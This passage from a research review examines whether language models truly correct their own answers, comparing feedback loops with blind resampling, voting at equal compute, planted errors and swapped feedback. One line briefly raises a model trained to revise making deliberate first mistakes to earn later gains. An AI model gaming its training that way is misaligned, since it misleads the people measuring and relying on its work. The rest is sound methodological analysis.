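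In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce a special marker for either "stop" or "refine" after its first answer. The probability of each marker gives a graded measure of confidence, so sensitivity can be measured without choosing a threshold. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher "stop" score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76% when it was taught to check answers before being taught to correct them, compared with 71% when it was taught both at once. That is a real but modest improvement in judgement, and a developer can still set the threshold separately, depending on how much harm a bad edit would do.

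### What to report beside a fall in harmful edits

A paper that reports fewer harmful edits should also report how many needed edits the model stopped making. The sets of correct and faulty work should be as similar as possible, and the faulty set should include some work that looks finished, because a change in threshold barely affects how often the model edits work with obvious faults. Readers can calculate d' and *c*, and the uncertainty in each, from the two edit rates and the number of tasks in each set. The paper should also report how many repairs succeed, because many edits to faulty work don't fix it.

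If a script applies the model's decision, the paper should also count explicit KEEPs, answers kept by default and unusable replies separately. If the paper tests a gate, it should compare the gate with always keeping and always revising, on questions not used to build it. If the model was trained to revise, the paper should report the accuracy of its first answers, which would reveal deliberate first mistakes, and the share of answers it changes, which would reveal whether it has stopped making edits.

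## How much of the improvement is just another attempt?

When a feedback loop uses an answer key or a test suite to send back only the failed answers, it can raise accuracy even if the model cannot judge whether an answer is right.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Let *p* be the accuracy of the first answers and *r* the chance that a retry succeeds on a question the model has failed. The first attempt leaves a share 1 − *p* of the questions unsolved, and each retry leaves a fraction 1 − *r* of those still unsolved. After *k* retries:

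```
accuracy = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - r)^k
```

With *p* = 0.6, *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 3, accuracy reaches 1 − 0.4 × 0.8³, or about 79.5%. The loop gains almost 20 points without diagnosing a single error, and a paper that compares only the first and last scores would credit the feedback with all of it. (This is the earlier formula for repeated rounds with the corruption rate set to zero.)

The value of *r* is usually well below *p*, because the questions a model has failed tend to be the hard ones. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026, not the Yang of the confidence and critique scores) gives an example from coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the agents would have solved 98.6% of tasks within three tries, but they solved 81.2%. The 98.6% figure implies that about 76% of first attempts succeeded. For the total to reach only 81.2%, each of the two retries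 must have succeeded only about 12% of the time.

That 12% is itself an average over very different tasks. *r* falls as the easier questions are solved, just as the correction rate does over repeated rounds. In the example with *p* = 0.6, if half the failed questions had a 40% chance of success on each retry and the other half had none, accuracy after three retries would be 75.7% instead of 79.5%.

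Yang's alternative explanation for the shortfall is that the failed attempt stays in the prompt and makes the next one worse. That may well happen, but differences in difficulty would produce the same kind of shortfall even if every retry started with a clean prompt. The figures are better evidence against a constant success rate than for any particular reason it falls.

### Blind resampling and placebo feedback

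To find out what feedback adds, an experimenter needs a loop that retries without it. Blind resampling asks the original question again without showing the model its earlier answer or any comment on it. Placebo feedback shows the earlier answer with a notice that doesn't identify any specific error, such as a statement that the answer was wrong.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used both on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, wrote one program per task. Tests then picked out the failures, and the model had up to eight retries at each:

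| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before any retry) | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the original task (blind resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was incorrect (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output (real feedback) | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

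(The sizes are in billions of parameters.)

Against the first score, real feedback looks valuable, with a gain of 12.2 points for the smallest model. But blind resampling gained 18.3. The gain from real feedback splits into three parts:

```
gain = (resampling - first score) + (placebo - resampling) + (feedback - placebo)

1.5B:   12.2 = 18.3 - 6.1 + 0.0
3B:     13.7 = 18.0 - 6.9 + 2.6
7B:     10.1 = 11.1 - 1.8 + 0.8
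```

The extra attempts therefore account for more than the whole gain. Seeing the failed program reduced the gain, and adding the test output restored little or none of it. The losses from seeing the program were significant for the 1.5B and 3B models. For the 7B model, all four kinds of retry scored about the same. None of the differences between real and placebo feedback was significant, though with 378 tasks a benefit of two or three points would be easy to miss.

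Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The smallest model wrote 63,000 tokens with it, compared with 129,000 with real feedback and 345,000 when told to diagnose the failure first. Part of the difference arose because blind resampling solved tasks sooner, and a solved task needs no more retries.

*r* also falls in these results. Roughly half of the gain came in the first two retries. For the 1.5B model under blind resampling, this implies a success rate of about 11% per retry for the first two and about 5% for the remaining six.

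Retries need some randomness. Verma generated the first answers with randomness off and found that retries at the same setting returned exactly the same program. Verma therefore increased the randomness for every kind of retry. Without this change, blind resampling would have an *r* of zero, and any feedback would look good in comparison.

It is less clear whether the content of the feedback helps at all than whether it beats resampling. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled test of small coding models, showing the failed code with facts from running the program produced a net 15 more repairs than showing it with generic bullet points in the same format, a significant difference. But those facts, too, failed to beat blind resampling, and mostly offset the harm of showing the failed code.

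### Why a failed attempt gets in the way

Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model shown its own failed program makes small edits to it instead of taking the different approach it needs. To measure this, Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts. When the model saw its earlier program, 33% to 68% of retries were more than 95% similar to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

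The right fix for a bug may be a single character, so high similarity isn't a fault in itself, but many of these small edits failed. Asking for a diagnosis first reduced the similarity somewhat. It was also the most successful of the three methods that showed the failed program, except at 1.5B, where all three tied.

Long prompts might simply distract small models. Verma tested this by adding solved examples from other tasks to the prompt, and found no significant change. That isn't a perfect control, because those programs were correct. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a closer one with failed work, on difficult problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. They gave two models the same failed proofs under different prompts, with four independent tries at each problem:

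| Added to the theorem and the instruction to prove it | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| A notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| The notice and the model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |
| The notice, the model's failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |

Including the model's own failed proof in the prompt cut the number of solved problems by more than half, while including a failed proof of another theorem did little harm. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its own failed proof in 60.8% of tries when the prompt included it, and in 1.6% when the prompt included the other theorem's proof instead.

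The error message helped Qwen recover, but not DeepSeek-Prover. Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used syntax from an older version of Lean, which an error message can point out directly. Even then, the full feedback did no better than a plain instruction to prove the theorem. The success rate per attempt was about the same, but the successes with feedback covered fewer problems.

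Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked for the cause by measuring how likely six models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, were to repeat a failed call to a software tool. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the one that failed was 6% before the attempt and 54% once the prompt contained the call and its error message. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and about 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the prompt.

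When Gumaan deleted the failed call and started again with randomness off, the models repeated that call 2.6 times as often as when the failure stayed in the prompt, because the same prompt produced the same output. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The description keeps the diagnosis but leaves out the text that the model tends to copy.

Anchoring probably does less harm when the failed attempt is closer to being right. Verma repeated the test with the 1.5B model at full numerical precision and found almost the same loss. DeepSeek-Coder, from a different developer, lost 13.8 points to anchoring at 1.3B and 4.5 at 6.7B. Across all six versions, models with better first answers lost less, with a correlation of 0.96. Six data points are very few, and two of them are from the same model, but the correlation is still about 0.92 without the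 weakest model.

Larger models can still anchor on their failed attempts. Qwen3.6-27B is nearly four times the size of Verma's largest model, yet it performed much worse when it saw its failed proofs. Li and Li had deliberately chosen hard problems for it, so the quality of the failed attempt may matter more than the size of the model.

### Comparing at equal cost

Blind resampling needs a way to recognize a right answer. Tests do that for code and a proof checker does it for Lean, but most questions have neither. The usual alternative is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and a script keeps the most common answer.

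Voting lets an experimenter compare revision with resampling for the same amount of computation. A single round of critique and revision can take three calls to the model, so comparing the result with one answer unfairly favors revision. Huang and colleagues made this point about debate, in which several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. On GSM8K, a debate using nine responses scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

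Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched token use more closely. The model produced 16 separate answers to each question, and Mirzaei used votes among subsets of them to plot accuracy against the number of tokens written. Mirzaei then compared each competing method with voting at the number of tokens that method was measured to use. The test used 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

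Out of 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting and ten were reliably worse. (Only two of the ten survive a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.) These are the results for Self-Refine with three rounds of revision:

| Qwen2.5 model and task | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the same token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
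| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer in five of the six settings. It seems to have lost to voting mainly because it used five or six times as many tokens without any net benefit, rather than because it did much damage. The totals don't show whether it left the answers alone or corrected as many as it corrupted.

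A version of Reflexion looked better on the 1.5B model only because the model marked all its first answers correct and never retried, so the method used little more compute than a single answer. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and retry, the method scored lower than voting. At 7B on MATH-500, the forced version scored 63.3%, compared with 73.5% for voting with the same compute.

In another test, Mirzaei had the model write eight answers, then compared letting it pick the best with taking a vote among the same eight. Voting was better by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models and by 1 to 2 points for the 7B model, though the 7B difference was not statistically significant. So at least for small models, judging their own answers is a poor use of tokens.

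Mirzaei counted only the tokens a model writes, which favours revision because a model revising its work also has to read its earlier attempt. In a longer experiment by Li and Li, each repair attempt took more than 9,000 tokens of input, while a fresh attempt took fewer than 150. With a total of 200,000 tokens per run, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 points for Qwen and 73 for DeepSeek-Prover. When they counted only the tokens written, Qwen's repairs matched fresh attempts at a budget of 20,000 tokens, but repair did not come out ahead under any way of counting. The experiment used only 11 problems per model, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, especially for Qwen.

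All this evidence comes from code and mathematics tasks, and none of it comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Voting also needs answers that a script can compare. Two good essays will never match word for word, so there is no majority. Mirzaei accepts that revision might do better on such tasks.

### Two results that seem to favour refinement

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Refining Over Resampling*. Their method generates eight answers to each problem, puts each one through four rounds of critique and correction, and takes a vote among the results. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 81.6%, from 79.0% with an ordinary eight-answer vote. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 29.4% to 58.0%.

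Both methods start from eight answers, but each round of refinement takes three calls to the model, so the refined version uses 104 calls per problem and the ordinary vote uses eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't hold computation equal. It shows that refining eight answers can be better than leaving them alone, but not whether a developer should refine them or sample more.

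Most of the jump from 29.4% to 58.0% came from rewriting the answers rather than from finding faults in them, since the method still reached 55.6% without the critique step. The starting score is also suspiciously low. In Mirzaei's test, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size got 47.3% on a sample of these problems, giving one answer per problem. Perhaps many of the original answers were incomplete or in the wrong format, and the rewriting fixed that.

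*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), a later paper by much of the same team, compares refinement with voting at equal computation. The model revises each answer until a revision leaves it unchanged, then uses the remaining computation for a fresh answer. The revision prompt includes a no-change option, which tells the model to copy the solution word for word if it needs no correction. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method tied with voting on three of five competition-maths benchmarks and lost on the other two by up to 7.3 points. Both reached 84.6% on MATH-500, so an ordinary vote with more computation scored higher than the earlier paper's refined vote, although the two set-ups aren't identical.

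Revision was faster than voting for the same total computation, because a computer can check many tokens of unchanged text at once but must write new text one token at a time. On a subset of MATH-500, the adaptive method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question and voting took 176.5 seconds, with the same accuracy. When Bilal and colleagues limited the time instead, the two methods were equally accurate and voting used less than half as much computation. A developer's choice therefore depends on whether time or computation is scarcer.

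Even within the adaptive method, generating new answers helped more than revising the original ones. Revision added at most 2.5 points, while new answers added between 3 and 6. How the method compared with voting depended largely on whether revision fixed more answers than it broke. Voting was better by 8.7 points on average when revision broke more than it fixed, while the adaptive method was better by only 1.3 points when fixes exceeded breakages by at least 0.25 percentage points.

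The adaptive method's largest wins came from fixing the answer format rather than the reasoning. In two settings with Google's Gemma 4, it beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points. Only about 40% of the model's first solutions ended with the answer in the required box, but nearly all did after revision.

### How people do under the same conditions

Revision by models may often amount to another attempt. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people. It gave five language models and crowdworkers without special expertise the same questions twice, showing them an earlier answer the second time.

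On MalAlgoQA, a multiple-choice maths task, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. The models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. On a task of guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review's text, people's mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while all five models got worse.

To separate the effect of revision from that of a second attempt, Tao and colleagues also had each model answer again without seeing its first answer, and ran both procedures ten times. On MalAlgoQA, a maths task, and a set of questions about the timing of events, revision was no different from a fresh answer in eight of ten comparisons. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revision was 2.0 points worse on MalAlgoQA and 1.8 points better on the timing questions. That improvement was significant by the paper's own test, although Tao and colleagues write that revision never significantly beat a fresh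 answer.

On film ratings, revision was worse than a fresh answer for every model. The prompt probably caused some of this, because it included instructions to agree or disagree with the earlier rating and not to simply copy its explanation. A milder prompt, with instructions to make a change only if the model found a specific error, led to far fewer revisions and reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

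Tao and colleagues express these results as information gain, measured in bits. For a question with one right answer, it depends only on the probability of giving that answer before and after revision:

```
information gain = log2(probability after / probability before)
```

If revision raises the probability from 50% to 60%, the gain is 0.26 bits. If it lowers the probability, the gain is negative. For the ratings, the gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of the old squared error to the new. The people gained about 0.14 bits and Claude lost about 0.18. The common scale makes the tasks easier to compare, but as the researchers point out, it only restates the changes in accuracy and error. It is therefore not further evidence that revision adds nothing.

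They also argue that revision can't reduce a model's uncertainty without outside information. That would be true of a reasoner who had already worked out everything that follows from the question. People and models haven't done that, so more thinking can help even without new facts. The people in the experiment improved without being told anything about which answers were right.

Tao and colleagues tested fresh answers as a control only for the models, so we don't know how much people would have gained from doing the questions again without seeing an earlier answer. With majority voting, human accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 90.3% to 97.6%. But the second-pass data had about twice as many human answers per question as the first, including revisions of other people's answers, and a larger vote is usually more accurate. The study is good evidence that people gained from a second pass and these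 models mostly didn't, but much weaker evidence that people were correcting specific errors.

### When the first prompt leaves something out

Another attempt can also look like self-correction when the revision prompt contains instructions the first prompt lacked, as in Self-Refine's task of writing text that includes 20 to 30 given words.

Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5 and added one sentence to the first prompt, "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts." The scores are the share of the given words that appeared in the text:

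| | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| As Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Same prompts, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| With the clearer first prompt | 81.8% | 75.1% |

The added sentence raised the first score by 28.8 points, more than three times the gain from revision in the rerun. This took one model call, while the revision loop used seven. With the requirement stated from the start, revision lowered the score by 6.7 points.

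The new sentence also asked for a paragraph, while the examples in the original prompt were single sentences, and a longer text has more room for 30 words. Huang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from stating the requirement and how much from allowing more space. Either way, the model did better because it had better instructions, without needing to correct anything.

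Blind resampling wouldn't have exposed this problem, because new answers to the same vague prompt would also have left out words, and revision would have scored higher. The prompts for the first attempt and every resampled attempt need to contain all the task requirements found in any revision prompt, including format and length.

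## How can one tell whether a revision responds to the error and the feedback?

Even if revision beats blind resampling when every prompt contains the same instructions, the model may not have found its mistake, as the gift-bag example showed. To link a revision to a particular error or comment, an experimenter can plant an error and see whether the model finds it, change the feedback and see whether the revision changes too, or compare the model's changes with those requested in the feedback.

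### Planting a known error

A model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may simply have failed to check its answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by placing the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. In one example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is, and the model's reply already contained "The answer is 3." The model stopped without correcting it. When the user supplied the same wrong answer along with the question, the model replied that the answer was 2.

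Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the blind spot:

```
blind spot = 1 - (accuracy with the error in the model's reply
                  / accuracy with the error in the user's message)
```

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models with downloadable weights and no special training in reasoning. The planted errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in long solutions. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often make the correction but didn't start it. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot.

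Tsui traces the gap to training data. In five common training datasets, the median example contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them about maths, reduced its blind spot on maths problems by about three quarters.

The two versions also differ in whether a reply is expected, since a model would normally stop after finishing an answer but would normally reply to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from the effect of who seems to have made the error. The model isn't asked for a review either, so 64.5% is not an estimate of how many errors a review would miss. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and moved them into a user's message, the models corrected them in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of those corrections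 might have come from trying again.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's working and kept the problems on which the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model, in the same words each time, to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they first repeated the false step verbatim as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. Another model judged whether the first model explicitly called the step wrong.

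| Model (30 maths problems each) | False step only in the model's own working | Repeated under the most effective label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76.7% | 93.3% |

Relabelling produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. (The gain for gpt-oss-20B was one of the two exceptions.)

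Repeating a step also draws attention to it, which could hint at where the error is. When Chen and colleagues repeated the step inside Qwen's own working, the rate rose by only 6.7 points. Enclosing the step in tags with no role label brought the rate to 40.0%, compared with 70.0% for the memory label. Setting the step apart therefore explains part of the effect, and the label adds to it.

But relabelling did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers. The models had often recalculated the right value without mentioning the false one, so the label mainly changed whether they pointed out the error. A study that counts only errors the models acknowledge would miss these corrections.

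Both studies planted an error in every item. A model that disputes whatever a user or a memory entry tells it would get a perfect score, so the test also needs sound steps in the same positions. The results also make feedback loops harder to compare, because a script that pastes the model's answer into a new user message may get more errors flagged than one that leaves the answer in the model's own turn, even with the same model and request.

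### Making the feedback complete and correct

Planting an error tests whether a model can detect it. To test whether the model can use feedback, an experimenter can point out the errors instead. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used writing tasks that a program can check completely, such as producing a text of an exact length or putting given words in set positions. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete. The model could revise up to eight times.

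Average success for the 19 model configurations ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size was a poor guide, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. However, each model started from its own draft, and the scores include drafts that were right the first time. The team therefore had some of the models revise identical drafts on 240 exact-length tasks:

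| Other model | Its success on Llama's drafts | Its success on its own drafts | Llama's success on that model's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1% | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.8% | 25.4% | 81.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 12.9% | 8.3% | 85.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76.2% of its own drafts, so it won every comparison by at least 42 points, a margin that better starting drafts can't explain.

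Another of the team's experiments measures response more directly. They kept the text fixed and changed only the target length, and with it the number of words the model was told to add or delete. A model that acts on that number should lengthen the text more when asked for 20 extra words than when asked for five. Gemma's typical edit followed the request fairly closely, but Qwen3 30B-A3B's median edit left the length unchanged for every tested request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Gemma's low success rate in the full loop shows that roughly following the feedback isn't enough when the target is exact.

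Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs also repeated an earlier draft word for word. In 83 of Llama's runs that had begun to repeat, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and reports from the prompt, leaving the current draft and its report. Llama became 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%.

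These tasks are narrow, and a model that is bad at counting words will fail however closely it tries to follow the report. A separate team used harder reasoning problems in *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A feedback model saw the correct answer, plus a worked solution where one existed, and commented on each failed attempt. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the comment. After up to ten rounds, Claude 3.7 and several Llama models had levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% short of that accuracy.

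The content of the comments mattered. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed comments and 46.7% when it learned only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems out of 30. On multiple-choice questions, a model could in principle succeed just by trying a different option each time, but the models often stuck to one or two.

Jiang and colleagues then had another model sort the problems that Claude still hadn't solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark, to "feedback resistance", a failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. These percentages are of the remaining errors, which may be few. The label covers both a model that ignores a comment and one that tries to follow it but can't. On multiplication with altered rules, no model scored above 20% after ten rounds, which looks at least partly like inability. Since only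 wrong answers were sent back for revision, the experiment couldn't measure whether the same comments would lead a model to change correct answers to wrong ones.

### Revising with and without a user's comment

Both of those experiments gave the models a diagnosis, so neither measured what the models could have found alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, combined planted errors with controlled feedback. They had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each strong answer to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, maths and logic. Some versions swapped cause and effect, reversed a condition or replaced a name. Others left out something crucial, such as the part of a database command that limits it to deleting inactive users.

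Gemini also wrote short comments of the kind a hurried user might send. Two models then revised the faulty answers with or without a comment, and a stronger model checked whether the fault was gone:

| What the model saw besides the conversation and the faulty answer | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A comment that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A comment naming the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
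| A comment saying how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The two weaker comments had a smaller test, with 400 faulty answers each instead of 2,000. The paper's text also gives lower figures for Qwen than its tables do, 42.7% with no comment and 77.9% with the fix.)

About a third of Qwen's gain came from being told that something was wrong, and the rest depended on the comment's content. Gemini gained less because it had fixed most of the faults without help.

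The top row is the best evidence of error detection, because the model had to find the fault itself. The bottom row mostly measures whether the model can carry out an instruction. Even in the top row, detection was easier than it would be in ordinary use, because both prompts told the model to identify what was wrong with the original answer, and every answer had a planted fault. The model therefore never had to decide whether a change was needed, and there were no sound answers it could have made worse.

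In 1,000 cases from real conversations, comments raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted faults because the automated checker agreed less with human annotators. Its agreement score was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

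Asking a judge which version is better is a poor substitute for checking whether the fault is gone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had removed the planted fault only when it saw the comment. They showed both versions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time.

### Swapped and misleading feedback

If a comment explains how to fix an answer, a model that checks the comment and one that simply obeys it will produce the same revision. Wrong feedback distinguishes them, because a model that follows a false complaint is complying without having detected an error.

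One way to create wrong feedback is to give each answer the comment meant for another. Unlike placebo feedback, this keeps the format and the technical detail and removes only the match with the error. Li and Li did this with the error messages in their Lean experiment. Some of the swapped messages came from any other problem, while others also matched the original's length and type of error. The table shows the number of problems solved:

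| Error message | Qwen, failed proof shown | Qwen, proof hidden | DeepSeek-Prover, failed proof shown | DeepSeek-Prover, proof hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 33 | 14 | 35 |
| The correct one | 40 | 41 | 12 | 30 |
| Another problem's | 26 | 39 | 16 | 32 |
| Another problem's, matched | 27 | 47 | 12 | 32 |

(Qwen attempted 167 problems and DeepSeek-Prover 137.)

When Qwen could see its failed proof, it solved 22 more problems with the correct message than with no message. It solved eight or nine more with a wrong message, so only 13 or 14 of the 22 depended on the message matching the error. This difference is still evidence that Qwen used the message's content. Most of it came from the proofs in outdated syntax, where Qwen solved 25 of 50 problems with the correct message and 15 with a matched wrong one. When the failed proof was hidden, the correct message had no clear advantage,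 perhaps because Qwen had nothing to apply it to. DeepSeek-Prover showed no benefit from correct messages in either case.

Swapped feedback can also work about as well as the correct feedback. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), models repaired robot-control programs. Feedback for the right category of failure led to a recovery rate 0.8 points lower than feedback for a different category, with a 95% interval from 6.3 lower to 4.8 higher. In earlier tests, though, short advice suited to the task did better than instructions without any content. The advice may have been useful whatever had gone wrong. If so, swapping comments between failures at the same task is a weak control, because the wrong comment still contains useful advice.

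*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) provides clearer evidence that the content of feedback matters. On one code-repair task, feedback about the actual error raised the pass rate from 14.3% to 46.9%, while generic and mismatched feedback didn't help. On another task, error reports gave erratic results, but an explanation of the underlying cause led to a successful repair in all five runs. With so few tasks, these results mostly show that whether revisions respond to the feedback's content can vary from one problem to the next.

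Plausible but false information is a harder test than a comment about some other problem, which is often easy to dismiss as irrelevant. In their role-relabelling study, Chen and colleagues took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted a false value and counted how often the model used it in its final answer. Qwen2.5-72B adopted 83% of the false values that appeared in its own working, but at most 3.3% of those from a user, a tool or the system's memory. When Chen and colleagues told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the adoption rate for false values from memory rose from 3.3% to 70%.

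So a model may check outside information under one prompt and follow it under another. A false value also differs somewhat from a complaint about a finished answer. In Bui's experiment, a vague complaint alone often led models to make sound work worse.

A simple way to report such tests is to subtract the share of wrong comments a model follows from the share of correct ones. Suppose one model follows 95% of correct comments and 90% of wrong ones, while another follows 80% and 10%. The first looks better if all the feedback is correct, but the difference is 5 points for the first and 70 for the second. (These numbers are invented.)

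### Reading what the revision changed

Scores don't reveal whether a model tried to follow a comment and failed, or changed something else. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, compared revisions with the feedback that preceded them. Their measure, Seq@K, is the share of tasks a model solves within *K* attempts when it sees its earlier attempts and feedback after each failure. The more common Pass@K gives the model *K* independent attempts at the original prompt, so it amounts to blind resampling with a checker. For a single task:

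```
Pass@K = 1 - (1 - q)^K
Seq@K  = 1 - (1 - q_1)(1 - q_2)...(1 - q_K)

q   = chance that a fresh attempt succeeds
q_t = chance that attempt t succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed
```

If *q* is 20%, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 67%. If feedback raises the chance of success to 40% on every attempt after the first, the overall chance rises to 90%. If the model keeps resubmitting its first answer, the overall chance stays at 20%.

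On AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved half of 30 tasks in five independent attempts and all of them with feedback. But the feedback included the verdict on each item of the marking scheme, so this was far from intrinsic self-correction. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from independent retries had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08, 95% interval −0.47 to +0.31). The interval is wide, and independent retries produced no gain in 11 of the combinations, so the two abilities may be more closely related than the correlation suggests.

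Access to the marking scheme was also decisive on CLBench DKR, a benchmark of specialist reasoning. The researchers measured how many of the requirements that a first attempt had failed were met in the best later attempt:

| What the model received before a retry | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and news that they had failed | 34.4% |
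| A critique by a model that hadn't seen the marking scheme | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen it | 73.8% |

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 list each change the feedback requested and judge whether the next attempt made it. Claude had to quote evidence and couldn't see which model had written the attempt or whether it had passed. Of 842 revisions, 22% were unhelpful, meaning they satisfied none of the requests. Another 34% addressed some of the feedback, and 44% addressed all of it.

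Some unhelpful revisions contained plenty of new text. In one task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to advise on side jobs and decline any other topic. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback pointed out that it should have declined. GPT-5.2 kept answering and failed all five attempts, changing only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions.

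In coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous failed attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the feedback included the function name that the tests required. Qwen's fourth attempt noted the mismatch in a comment but kept the old name, and its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Qwen acknowledged the error without correcting it, the reverse of the silent corrections in the role-relabelling study, so an admission of error is no substitute for checking the answer.

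Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened mostly on AdvancedIF and CLBench DKR, where an answer has to meet many requirements, and less often in coding. A score for how well a revision follows the feedback would not count these new errors, just as a correction rate does not count corruption.

The labels are fairly consistent but not certain. A second model put 80% of a sample of revisions in the same category as the first, and disagreed most on CLBench DKR. No people labelled these revisions, and both annotators were Claude models, as were three of the models that wrote the revisions.

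A revision that matches a request also doesn't show that the request caused the change. Fresh attempts on CLBench DKR repaired more than a third of the failed requirements without feedback, so some of the revisions in the 44% would probably have satisfied the requests anyway. The annotator also counted a request as satisfied if the previous attempt had already met it and the new one still did. The same annotator could provide a baseline for the 44% by comparing the feedback with fresh attempts made without it.

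## How can revisions of open-ended text be measured without an answer key?

An essay, a plan or a design has no correct answer to check it against, so a grader must decide which version is better before anyone can count corrections and corruptions. The grader is often another language model, and such graders can miss a lot. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro barely favoured the corrected answers in the planted-fault experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

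### What graders reward besides quality

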